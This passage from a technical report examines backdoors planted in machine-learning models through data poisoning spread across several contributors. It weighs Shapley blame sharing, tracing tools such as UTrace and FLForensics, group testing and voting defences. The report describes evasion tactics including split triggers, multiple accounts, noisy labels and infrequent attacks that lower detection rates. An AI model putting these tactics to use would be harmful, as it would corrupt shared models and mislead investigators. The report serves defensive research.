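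*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating a Shapley value for every data point and adding up the values of each party's points. In the example above, the 500 poisoned documents are interchangeable, so each gets 1/500 and A's total is 1/2 however many accounts it uses. The method also accounts for how much data each party supplies. If A supplies 245 of the 250 documents that a backdoor needs and B supplies the other 5, ordinary Shapley shares are 1/2 each, while this method gives A 98% and B 2%. Its weakness is that it treats the set of data points as fixed, and Burnat and Davidson note that a party can also change that set by creating copies or paraphrases.

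Their remedy is to group data that appears to be the same and calculate shares for the groups. This removed the gain from submitting copies, but it had no effect on a provider who put different examples in each account. No two examples were alike enough to connect the accounts, so that provider's payment still rose by 61%. Only evidence of who owned the accounts helped in that case. Clients in a split-trigger attack pose a similar problem, since each marks its own pictures with a different piece of the trigger. When the program wrongly linked unrelated data often enough, grouping even made the gain from splitting larger than it had been without grouping.

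### Shares for innocent contributors

A harmless contribution that completes a backdoor also gets a share of the blame. In Chen and colleagues' merge, the success rate was 0% for the attacker's model alone, 5% for the innocent coding model alone and 92.5% for both together. If we assume a 0% success rate for the starting model, the attacker's share is (0 + 87.5)/2 = 43.75 points and the innocent developer's is larger, at (5 + 92.5)/2 = 48.75 points.

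One reply is to change what it means for a contributor to be absent. Let v(S) be the strength of the backdoor when the contributors in S send what they actually sent and everyone else sends an ordinary contribution of the same kind. This turns the swap test for merged models into a way to calculate shares. Replacing the coding model with another ordinary model would make little difference, so its share would be close to zero and the attacker would get nearly all the blame. The two halves of a matched adapter pair would still get about half each, as they should. But someone has to decide what counts as an ordinary contribution, and a hospital that passed on poisoned files in good faith would still get a share.

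Another reply accepts that the innocent contribution had an effect and considers fault separately. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find the same approach in an influential American restatement of the law on civil wrongs, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. They show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to these two steps. If a backdoor needs both A and B, and a court gives A nine times B's weight, A's share is 9/10 and B's is 1/10. An innocent party with a weight of zero would pay nothing in that case. The weights have to come from evidence about what each party knew and did, because v doesn't include this information.

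### Choosing what to measure

The four properties hold for any v, so they don't determine which v the hospitals should use. Suppose a model built from A's data alone has an attack success rate of 70%, one built from B's alone has 10%, and one built from both has 90%.

| Definition of v | A's share of the total | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| the attack success rate itself | 83% | 17% |
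| 1 if the rate is at least 80%, otherwise 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 if the rate is at least 50%, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0% |

All three definitions are defensible, and B's share ranges from nothing to half.

Similar choices have large effects on real data. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued the same training examples using two common measures of a classifier's quality, accuracy and the F1 score. On a credit dataset, the two Shapley rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so examples that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. The two Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Banzhaf rankings were more consistent than Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the correlation was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley.

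Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied an easily overlooked choice about how to treat sets too small to train a sensible model. They varied only the size below which a set counted as no data, up to a tenth of the dataset. On credit data, this moved the median data point's payment by about five times the average payment. They also showed that a dishonest evaluator can search efficiently for a definition that favours chosen contributors. Leave-one-out scores avoid the small-set problem because they use only the full dataset and sets with one member missing.

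The choice of v also determines whether a share relates to the backdoor at all. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses Shapley values to identify malicious clients and bases v on the model's average accuracy. This can expose clients who damage the model, but a well-made backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. The hospitals would instead need to measure the attack success rate, which they can do only after finding the trigger.

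Agreeing on v before anyone knows the results would prevent the worst manipulation. It would not make the agreed definition the only correct one.

### Splitting a repair bill

Efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the whole, causes a more basic problem. When a backdoor needs both A and B, A alone has no effect, but removing A from the pair disables the backdoor. A's share of 1/2 is the average of these two results and doesn't describe either. The effect belongs to the pair, but efficiency requires the rule to divide it. Wang and Jia note that many uses of data values don't need efficiency, since finding bad data only requires a ranking. Anyone who publishes Shapley shares could publish the interactions alongside them.

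The shares of a repair bill do need to add up to the total. If removing the backdoor costs $60,000 in the three-hospital example, A would pay $40,000 and B and C would pay $10,000 each under the Shapley split.

Lawyers face the same problem when two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that each person's contribution is not zero even though neither fire was necessary. They suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for cases in which one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to pay their part. Chockler and Halpern, asking whether two people who broke a $100 bottle together should pay $50 each, mention that American law often lets a victim collect everything from one wrongdoer. In the economic model in *Causation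 and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Shapley shares give potential wrongdoers the best incentives to avoid harm, because the victim always gets full compensation. The NESS test does this too, but the paper favors the Shapley value, partly for its formal properties.

In the legal cases, a court has already found that everyone paying did something wrong, but there may be no such finding against the hospitals. A would owe $40,000 even if it sent the only ordinary scans and B and C sent identical poison. Unweighted shares are reasonable only if the hospitals have agreed to share repair costs regardless of fault, as members of an insurance pool do. Otherwise, they need to establish fault first and weight the shares accordingly.

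A threshold above which a share proves guilt would fail for the same reason. In the example where the attacker used ten accounts, each account has a share of less than 1%, while hospital B, which may have copied the poison unknowingly, has 91%. Most thresholds would catch only B, and any threshold low enough to catch the attacker's accounts would also catch B.

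## What do tracing tools find when the poison comes from several sources?

Tracing tools can identify many culprits at once if every culprit's data carries the same mark, but they do much worse when the poisoned data looks clean. Newer tools start from one wrong answer by the finished model and look for the contributors whose material pushed the model towards it. This lets them catch duplicated poison that the leave-one-source-out test misses. However, they only list suspects and don't show which groups would have to be removed to end the backdoor. To find those groups, an investigator has to rebuild the model without them.

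### Pruning the innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, introduced the first of these tools, Poison Forensics. It needs the finished model, all the training data and one misclassified input, such as a stop sign with a yellow square that the model labels "speed limit". It works in rounds:

1. For each training example, the program estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model had not learned from that example.
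2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. It "unlearns" each cluster by training a copy of the model to give every label equal probability on those examples while still fitting the rest of the data.
4. If unlearning a cluster doesn't make the wrong answer less likely, the program treats the cluster as innocent and discards it. The next round divides what remains.

The program reports the remaining examples as poison when it can't discard any more. In a test with the yellow-square attack on small colour photographs, this took about three rounds. The model's loss on the attacker's label was 0.09 at first, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, and unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%.

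Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (recall). Influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures for the yellow-square attack. Shan and colleagues attribute these low scores to poisoning being a group effect in which each example contributes little.

The tool tends to miss poison that has little effect. In one attack, removing the poisoned examples it had missed lowered the success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of poisoned examples chosen at random. A contributor who deliberately sent weak poison might therefore never appear in the results.

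Poison Forensics sets no limit on the number of culprits, because it traces training examples, and identifying who supplied them requires other records. It does assume that at most half the training data is poisoned. Shan and colleagues never divided the poison among several owners, but they ran two similar tests. In one, they planted up to four separate backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and label, and the tool identified the poison behind the backdoor they were investigating with precision above 98.8%. In the other, they planted two triggers for the same label and put both on one input. The tool found both sets of poison with precision and recall above 98.4%, because examples that teach the same wrong label change the model in similar ways and end up in the same cluster.

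An attacker might instead try to force the poison into two clusters. Shan and colleagues tested this on face recognition by letting the attacker alter the poison to push two groups of it apart. The groups separated only partly, and precision and recall stayed at about 97%.

If the poison did split between the two clusters, the pruning rule could fail in two ways. If the backdoor needs the poison in both clusters, unlearning either one makes the wrong answer less likely, so the tool can't discard either. When this happens in the first round, the tool classifies the error as not caused by poisoning. If the poison in either cluster is enough on its own, actually removing one cluster would leave the wrong answer as likely as before, and the tool would discard poisoned data as clean.

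### Why unlearning is better than retraining here

Unlearning partly avoids the second error because it does more than remove data. It trains the model to be unsure about examples that carry the trigger, which works against any copies that remain. Rose and colleagues analyse this for tools that unlearn one data owner at a time. Suppose the trigger never appears in clean data and the model learns its training data perfectly. If the model gives the attacker's label probability p on a triggered input, then unlearning an owner who supplied a fraction r of the poison changes that probability to

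p + r(1/C − p)

where C is the number of possible labels. Unlearning an innocent owner leaves it at p. The table applies the formula to ten labels and a backdoor that always works (p = 1), with the poison divided equally.

| Guilty owners | Probability after retraining without one | Probability after unlearning one | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
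| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Retraining without one owner's data produces no change in any row, because the other owners' copies of the poison are enough to implant the backdoor. Unlearning that owner's data produces a change in every row, though the change shrinks as more owners contribute poison.

An attacker can hide the change by making the backdoor less certain. If p is only 0.2, unlearning one of four guilty owners lowers it to 0.175, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Rose and colleagues built such an attack by adding many random labels to the poisoned samples. With one guilty owner among ten, unlearning identified that owner in 22% of cases, but with four it identified none of them.

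### Scoring each owner's most suspicious examples

UTrace, Rose and colleagues' own tool, is for joint training in which cryptography hides every owner's records, even from the servers that train the model. During training, the servers periodically store a compressed gradient for each example, which records the direction in which that example pulls the weights. When the model misclassifies an input, UTrace calculates the gradient for that input paired with the attacker's label and compares it with the stored gradients. An example gets a high score if its stored gradients point in the same direction as the new one.

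An owner's score is the average of its highest-scoring examples (32 in the tests on colour photographs), so a large amount of clean data can't dilute a small amount of poison. Copies held by other owners don't lower an example's score either. For a given set of stored models, the score is the same whether one owner supplied the example or ten did.

UTrace assumes that fewer than half the owners are malicious. Rose and colleagues tested it with one to four malicious owners out of ten and divided the poisoned samples among them at random. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace and the unlearning method identified on colour photographs, at thresholds chosen to flag an innocent owner about one time in a thousand.

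| Attack | UTrace, 1 guilty | UTrace, 4 guilty | Unlearning, 1 guilty | Unlearning, 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The same with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong labels on one kind of picture, no trigger | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Slightly altered pictures, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Unlearning achieved the perfect results in the first row but falsely accused up to 2.5% of innocent owners, more than intended. With 20 owners, UTrace identified 89% of the guilty owners when two were guilty and 43% when eight were.

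UTrace usually still ranks the guilty above the innocent when it fails to identify them. For the attack with correct labels and four guilty owners, its ranking scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet almost no guilty owner passed the threshold. The threshold applies to standardised scores, which probably explains much of the difference. Suppose m of n owners are guilty and all have the same high score, while the others share the same low one. If the tool standardises across owners, each guilty owner lies

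√((n − m)/m)

standard deviations above the average. For ten owners, that is 3 when one is guilty but only 1.2 when four are. The evidence against each owner is as strong as before, but there are more owners like it. A threshold that looks for unusual owners therefore assumes, without saying so, that culprits are rare.

The result also depends on how many examples the tool averages. For the visible trigger with four guilty owners, averaging 64 examples instead of 32 cut the share identified from nearly 100% to under 40%.

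### Tracing clients from their updates

A server in federated training has no examples to score, only updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes FLForensics, which saves the shared model and every client's update at intervals, typically every tenth round. For one of the image tasks, this took about 15 gigabytes for 100 clients. After a wrong answer, the server gives client i the score

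sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

Here x is the misclassified input, y is the attacker's label, wₜ is the shared model in saved round t, gᵢₜ is the client's update, and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the attacker's label less likely, so a client whose updates point the opposite way gets a high score.

Some honest clients also score highly. If a hospital treats mostly pneumonia patients, its updates make the model more likely to answer "pneumonia" for any input, including a scan with a trigger for that diagnosis. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, with a random input in place of x. The pneumonia hospital scores highly on both, while a malicious client scores highly mainly on the triggered input. FLForensics groups clients with similar pairs of scores, keeps the groups whose average s is positive, and flags those with a low ratio of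 s′ to s.

In the main test on colour photographs, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, FLForensics without its second score flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients. The full method flagged none and found every malicious client. Poison Forensics, which the researchers gave access to all the clients' data, also found all 20 malicious clients but flagged 10 honest ones. On pictures of fruit, where 8 of 40 clients were malicious, Poison Forensics missed half of the malicious clients and flagged 12 honest ones, while FLForensics made no mistakes.

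FLForensics also worked when more clients were malicious. Out of 100 clients, it found all the malicious ones when there were 10 or 20, missed one when there were 30, and missed two when there were 40. It flagged no honest client in any of these tests. It judges each client by that client's own updates, so having many accomplices gives little protection.

The researchers prove a guarantee for FLForensics, which holds under these conditions:

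- Every client takes part in every saved round.
- Small changes in the weights change the loss in proportion.
- In every saved round, each malicious client's update, used alone, would make the wrong answer at least as likely as any honest client's update would.
- Each honest client's update would do at least as well as any malicious client's on a genuine input with the target label, and the server uses such an input for the second score.

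Under these conditions, a malicious client's first score is at least as high as that of an honest client with few examples of the target label. The gap s′ − s is also no larger for a malicious client than for any honest one. The proof sets no limit on the number of malicious clients, but it assumes that each one pushes the model towards the wrong answer by itself, which an attacker who divides up the work might avoid. The guarantee also allows ties, so the grouping step may not separate malicious clients from honest ones.

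The researchers acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice, and they tested attackers who break them. In these tests, attacking less often helped more malicious clients escape detection but made the backdoor less effective. When each malicious client attacked in half the rounds, chosen at random, FLForensics missed 10% of them and the backdoor's success rate was 54.5%. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, but the success rate fell to 20%.

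The tool can also flag honest clients when there is no working backdoor to trace. When the trigger was too small to have any effect, the tool missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged 10 honest ones. The hospitals would need to confirm that a trigger caused a wrong diagnosis before acting on the tool's results.

All these tools also work only if someone has kept the necessary records. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods relying on stored gradients don't carry over to code-completion models, because their builders don't keep the gradients. Secure aggregation would prevent FLForensics from seeing individual updates. Even complete records may mislead, because the suspects supply some of them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that a participant can steer attribution scores without harming the model's accuracy.

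### Pieces that differ and data that looks clean

When UTrace and FLForensics were tested with several culprits, each trigger-based attack gave every culprit the same whole trigger. Neither set of tests included a split trigger like DBA's, so we can only infer how well the tools would trace one.

FLForensics would probably catch at least some DBA clients. Lian and colleagues found that single pieces of a split trigger usually work fairly well alone, so an update trained on one bar should make the wrong answer more likely for a picture with all four bars. A client with a weak piece might escape. Different pieces could also cause problems for the rule that flags groups with a low ratio of s′ to s. The cut-off is the ratio for all the positive groups pooled, which is an average of their separate ratios. Suppose the malicious clients form two groups of equal weight, with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3,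 and no honest group has a positive score. The cut-off is then 0.2, so the tool misses the second group. If an equally large group of honest clients has a positive score and a ratio of 0.9, the cut-off rises to 0.43 and the tool flags both malicious groups. This problem doesn't arise when the malicious clients all resemble each other, because they form a single group.

Gradient scores would reveal little if an attacker trained each part to behave correctly on its own, as in MergeBackdoor. Rose and colleagues raise a similar concern about UTrace, which relies on poisoned examples pulling the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that poison might instead change how a network's earlier layers represent its inputs, with only an indirect connection to the attacker's goal. The tools already perform poorly on altered pictures with correct labels, which pull only slightly harder than ordinary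 data.

Data that completes a backdoor by providing contrast would probably get a low score too, because ordinary scans don't pull the model towards a wrong diagnosis, even if the backdoor wouldn't exist without them. The tools would therefore miss a cause of the backdoor, but the low score could help identify who sent the poison in the three-hospital example, which v cannot do. UTrace or FLForensics should give A a high score if A sent the poison, and B and C high scores if they did. That would at least show which hospitals' files to inspect.

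### Backdoors that nobody planted

A high score shows that a contributor's data taught the model some feature, but not that anyone planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. In one example, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in a standard photo collection and left the labels as "cat". A model trained on those pictures then tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. Every training label was correct, and someone could have collected similar pictures honestly.

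A model can have a trigger even if nobody tampered with its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original collection label it "tennis ball", and in another dataset antlers make a model label other things as deer. An attacker could exploit either feature as if it were a planted trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method for detecting backdoors must rely on an assumption, such as that triggers are small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each extra example changes the model most. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so there would be no reason to remove the planted one rather than the natural one.

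Later tracing tools rely on explicit assumptions of their own. UTrace relies on poisoned examples pulling the model towards the wrong answer, and FLForensics relies on a formal definition of what a malicious update does. Both start from a misclassified input, which shows which feature to look for, so they have an advantage over a tool that searches a dataset with no lead. But the input doesn't show whether someone planted that feature. If three contributors had each sent genuine photographs of cats in hats and the model then called a dog in a hat a cat, all three could get high scores. Whether to call that a backdoor depends on where the photographs came from and why the contributors sent them.

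### Testing groups instead of individuals

None of these tools identifies which groups the hospitals would have to remove together. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool for databases that language models retrieve text from. The tool is meant to find a set of texts whose removal stops a wrong answer, but it uses a language model to check each text separately, so two texts that mislead only in combination could both pass.

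Software engineers use delta debugging to shorten an input that crashes a program. They repeatedly delete parts of the input, keeping each deletion if the program still crashes, until every remaining part is needed. An investigator can do the same with contributors by rebuilding the model without some of them and checking whether the backdoor survives. The result is a minimal sufficient set, a group whose contributions together produce the backdoor but no longer do if any one is removed. This assumes for now that every rebuild clearly shows whether the backdoor survives and that extra contributions never weaken it.

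Removing contributors one at a time takes one rebuild for each, so a binary search is faster when there are many. Suppose the backdoor appears only when two particular contributors out of 100 are both included. The investigator puts all 100 in a list and uses binary search to find the shortest run from the start of the list that still produces the backdoor, which takes about seven rebuilds. The last contributor in that run must be one of the pair, since the backdoor fails without it. The investigator then keeps that contributor in every model and repeats the search to find the other. The whole search takes about 14 rebuilds, compared with 4,950 for testing every possible pair.

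In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed group testing, in which blood samples from several people are mixed and tested together, so that one negative result clears the whole group. This works because one infected sample is enough to make the mixture test positive. But if a backdoor needs data from both contributor A and contributor B, a group that contains only one of them tests negative, and clearing everyone in it would be a mistake.

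The size of the groups matters too. If ten contributors all sent the same poison, any one of them is enough, and each has a one-half chance of being included in a given model, only one model in 1,024 leaves out all ten. Nearly every model has the backdoor, so investigators learn almost nothing from the tests. Lowering the chance to one tenth leaves out all ten in 35% of models. If the backdoor needs all ten, the groups must be large, because small groups would rarely include them all.

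Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem with individual examples. To measure the strength of features, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a dataset. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, each half contained so much poison that adding more barely changed the models. Their measure of a feature's effect then separated poisoned from clean examples only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the score rose to 0.99.

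### From sufficient sets to repairs

A minimal sufficient set shows one way the backdoor could have arisen. The hospitals also need minimal repair sets, groups whose removal ends the backdoor, which comes back if any member is restored. A repair has to remove at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.

In the three-hospital example, the backdoor appears if A and at least one of B and C contribute. The investigator doesn't know this and starts from the finished model, which has the backdoor.

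| Rebuild | Hospitals included | Backdoor? | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | no | A is needed, and removing A is a repair |
| 2 | A, C | yes | B can be left out |
| 3 | A | no | C is needed once B is out, so {A, C} is a minimal sufficient set |
| 4 | A, B | yes | removing C alone is no repair, and {A, B} is also sufficient |

After the third rebuild, a cautious investigator would not yet clear B, which dropped out only because it was tested before C. Testing C first would have given {A, B}. The fourth rebuild corrects this by checking whether removing C is enough.

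The investigator now knows that every repair must remove at least one source from {A, C} and at least one from {A, B}. Removing A does both, so {A} is a minimal repair set. A repair that keeps A must remove both B and C. The third rebuild confirmed that this works, and the second and fourth showed that removing only one of them doesn't, so {B, C} is the other minimal repair set. The search used four new models to find both sets, whereas the leave-one-source-out test would have used three and found only {A}.

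The number of possible repairs can grow quickly. In the dose example where 20 contributors each send 70 poisoned documents, any four of them are enough, so there are 4,845 minimal sufficient sets and 1,140 minimal repair sets, each with 17 members. Listing every repair set would be pointless, but an investigator can find one by removing every suspect's data and then adding the suspects back one at a time, leaving out anyone whose return restores the backdoor.

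A tracing tool can help investigators choose which groups to test first. In one experiment in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, FLForensics found 18 of 20 malicious clients. When the researchers retrained the model without the clients it flagged, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, even though two malicious clients remained.

### When the search goes wrong

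Training is noisy, so one rebuild may not show what a group of contributors usually produces. Suppose a sufficient set of contributors produces the backdoor in 75% of training runs and other sets never do. If the investigator trains each model only once, the first three steps of the three-hospital search can have different outcomes.

| Set reported as minimal | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
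| {A, C} | 75% | yes |
| {A, B} | 18.75% | yes |
| {A, B, C} | 6.25% | no |

The check for repairs is riskier. When the investigator removes C and trains on A and B, the backdoor has a 25% chance of not appearing. The investigator would then conclude that removing C is enough, and might also clear B. The next time the hospitals retrained on A's and B's data, the backdoor would have a 75% chance of returning.

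If clean models never show the behaviour, a single model with the backdoor therefore proves that a set of contributors can produce it, but a single model without it is only weak evidence that they can't. Accepting a negative result only after four negative runs in a row cuts the chance of missing the backdoor from 25% to 0.4%. This matters more in longer searches, where one wrong result misdirects every later step. If seven of the 14 rebuilds in the search through 100 contributors should show the backdoor, single runs would get all seven right only 13% of the time, compared with 97% for up to four runs each.

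Data that suppresses a backdoor, such as camouflage, causes errors that repetition can't fix. If contributors A and B each send the same poison, and C sends correctly labeled pictures that carry the trigger, C's pictures can cancel one contributor's poison but not both.

| Contributors included | Backdoor? |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes |
| B, C | no |
| A, C | no |
| A, B | yes |
| A | yes |
| B | yes |
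| C | no |

An investigator who removes contributors one at a time finds that removing either A or B ends the backdoor, but removing C does not. The investigator then identifies {A, B} as a minimal sufficient set. However, either A or B is enough when C is absent, so the true minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}. The rule for deriving repairs also fails here. Under that rule, a repair must remove both A and B, but removing A alone works as long as C stays.

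After removing A, the hospitals might notice that C's pictures also contain the trigger and remove C as a precaution. That leaves only B, and the backdoor returns. The hospitals therefore need to test the exact model they plan to use, even if they have already tested one with fewer contributors removed. A gradient-based tool might have helped them avoid this mistake. It should give A and B high scores and C a low one, because C's pictures pull the model away from the attacker's answer. Removing both A and B leaves a model without the backdoor.

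## What can a data consortium do when no single source can be blamed?

A consortium can repair its model, protect the next one and compensate anyone the backdoor has harmed without first settling who was to blame. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a repair set | ends this backdoor | useful data and a retraining | who planted it, and whether it can return |
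| Test combinations | finds some harmful combinations before release | extra models to build and test | triggers that nobody tries |
| Keep sources separate | limits what a few contributors can do | accuracy and speed | attackers with many accounts, modules that interact |
| Make the group pay | compensates victims without any tracing | innocent members may pay | the backdoor itself |

### Repair without blame

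The hospitals can find the model's minimal repair sets by rebuilding it without various groups of contributors, then choose the set whose removal loses the fewest scans. Suppose again that the backdoor appears if A and at least one of B and C contribute, so the minimal repair sets are {A} and {B, C}. If A supplied 5,000 scans, B 20,000 and C 30,000, removing A loses 5,000 scans and removing B and C loses 50,000. The hospitals would keep 45,000 more scans by removing A, even if A sent only ordinary scans and B and C sent the poison.

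Attackers can make this outcome more likely by adding copies of the poison, because the consortium would have to remove every copy to get rid of it. If an innocent hospital sent the only ordinary scans, the consortium can still remove them all by dropping that one hospital.

Removing A also leaves the poison in the data. If a new hospital joined next year with ordinary scans in the same format, the backdoor could return. The hospitals would need to test the model again whenever the membership changed, and they should tell A that its removal is not an accusation. If they can find the poisoned files, they should delete those instead and keep every member. In the example of twenty hospitals with 70 poisoned documents each, removing whole hospitals would mean losing 17 of them, while deleting the 1,400 poisoned documents would keep all twenty.

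After choosing what to remove, the hospitals can retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the material. Unlearning takes less computation but is less reliable. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that researchers began using it to repair damaged models only recently. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image classifier with up to 5,000 poisoned pictures and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not with 5,000. The tests also assumed the owner had identified all the poisoned pictures.

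A consortium can train the model further on clean data without excluding any contributor, but results have been mixed. This training nearly eliminated a backdoor in work by Souly and colleagues, left one of Lian and colleagues' backdoors largely intact, and activated the hidden behaviour in Gloaguen and colleagues' models.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Fifty contributors form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A consortium that releases one model built from all 50 should test that model first, because it includes the contributions from every pair and triple. Smaller combinations matter when users choose which adapters to load, or when members can withdraw data that was suppressing a backdoor. Testing these combinations takes little compute for adapters but a lot for data.

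Software testers face a similar problem when settings cause failures only in combination. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most software failures depend on one or two conditions, and nearly all depend on six or fewer. Testers therefore use covering arrays, which are sets of tests that together include every combination of a chosen number of conditions. These sets can be small because one test can cover many combinations.

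Nine models are enough to cover every combination of presence and absence for any pair of 50 contributors. The builder plans eight models and includes each contributor in a different selection of five. There are 56 ways to choose five models from eight, so every contributor can have a different selection. Any two selections overlap, so at least one model includes both contributors. Because the selections are different but equal in size, each contributor also appears in at least one model without the other. A ninth model with no contributors covers the case where both are absent.

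One contributor's data might plant a backdoor that another's data suppresses. One of these nine models would be trained on the poison but not on the suppressing data, provided no third contributor interferes.

Covering triples takes more models, but far fewer than one for each of the 19,600 triples. Each member of a triple is either in or out, so a triple has eight settings, and there are 156,800 settings in all. A model built from a random half of the contributors misses any given setting with probability 7/8. After 90 such models, the expected number of missed settings is 156,800 × (7/8)⁹⁰, or about 0.95. Because this average is below one, some set of 90 models must cover every setting.

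However, NIST's figures come from accidental failures, and an attacker who knew the consortium covered only triples could split a backdoor into four parts. The tests also have to make the backdoor appear. Plain requests can reveal an attack like *Colluding LoRA* but not one like MergeBackdoor, so the testers would need a detector as well.

If a test does reveal a backdoor, the next task is to find which combination produced it. D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, gave a method that needs at most about

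s × ℓ × log₂ t

tests, where t is the number of contributors, s is the largest possible number of harmful combinations, and ℓ is the largest number of contributors in any of them. For 50 contributors, this comes to about 11 tests for one harmful pair and 51 for three harmful triples. The formula is most accurate when t is large, and it assumes that tests are free of noise and that a harmful combination always shows up, whoever else is present.

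This method chooses each test in light of earlier results. If every model took weeks to train, the consortium might prefer to train them all at once. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) cites a design for that, but it replaces the factor s × ℓ with

(s + ℓ)^(s + ℓ + 1) / (s^s × ℓ^ℓ)

apart from a constant. The factor rises from 2 to about 20 for one pair, and from 9 to 384 for three triples.

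A consortium that can't test every combination could start with the ones people use most, and with parts that came from the same account or are recommended in each other's instructions. It could also test each new contributor's data in combination with the existing contributors' data. A 51st contributor adds 50 pairs and 1,225 triples to test.

In federated training with secure aggregation, the server can still examine groups of clients. *FedGT* (2023) gives the server a combined update from each of several overlapping groups and uses the results to infer which clients are probably malicious. Smaller groups make attackers easier to find but reveal more about each client. The method draws on ordinary group testing, so it could miss harm that arises only from a combination of clients.

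### One vote for each contributor

Another option is to keep the contributions separate. Suppose each of 50 contributors trains its own model, and the models vote on every scan. On one scan, 32 vote for "pneumonia" and 18 for "healthy". A malicious contributor can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. Six changed votes leave the count at 26 to 24, and a seventh makes a tie. So six or fewer contributors can't overturn the result, whatever they send and however closely they cooperate. In general, k contributors can't overturn a vote if the winner leads by more than 2k.

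This guarantee also applies to scans that carry a trigger. If the winning answer leads by 14 votes and at most six contributors are malicious, the same answer would have won had they all been honest. The one condition, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, is that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. Nobody needs to know what the trigger is or who planted it. Since each model learns from only one contributor, one hospital's ordinary scans can't complete another's backdoor.

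In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a guarantee of this kind for single training examples. Their method assigns each picture to a partition by a fixed rule, such as the sum of its pixel values, and trains one model per partition, so adding or removing a picture affects only one vote. Under that rule, a hospital with thousands of scans would have some in every partition, so a consortium has to divide the data by contributor instead. It also has to know who the contributors are, because an attacker with seven accounts would have seven votes. A hospital that unknowingly passed on copies of the poisoned data would also count as a malicious vote.

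Voting lowers accuracy because each model learns from only part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its last column shows how many added or removed training pictures the vote could withstand on at least half of the test pictures.

| Models voting | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
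|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, as most answers were wrong |

More models allow a wider margin, but here the models also agreed less often, so going from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and easier to overturn. The method works better on easier tasks such as classifying handwritten digits, where a vote among 1,200 models was 95.9% accurate and typically withstood 448 changes.

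Small consortia gain little from voting. With four hospitals, one malicious member cannot overturn an otherwise unanimous vote, but it can turn a three-to-one vote into a tie.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains each model on a random group of clients, which gives it more data than a single client would, but each malicious client then reaches more models. With five malicious clients among 50, 90% of models are free of them if each client trains alone, 58% if the groups have five members and 31% if they have ten. Grouping also lets one member's data complete another's backdoor, which can't happen when each client trains alone.

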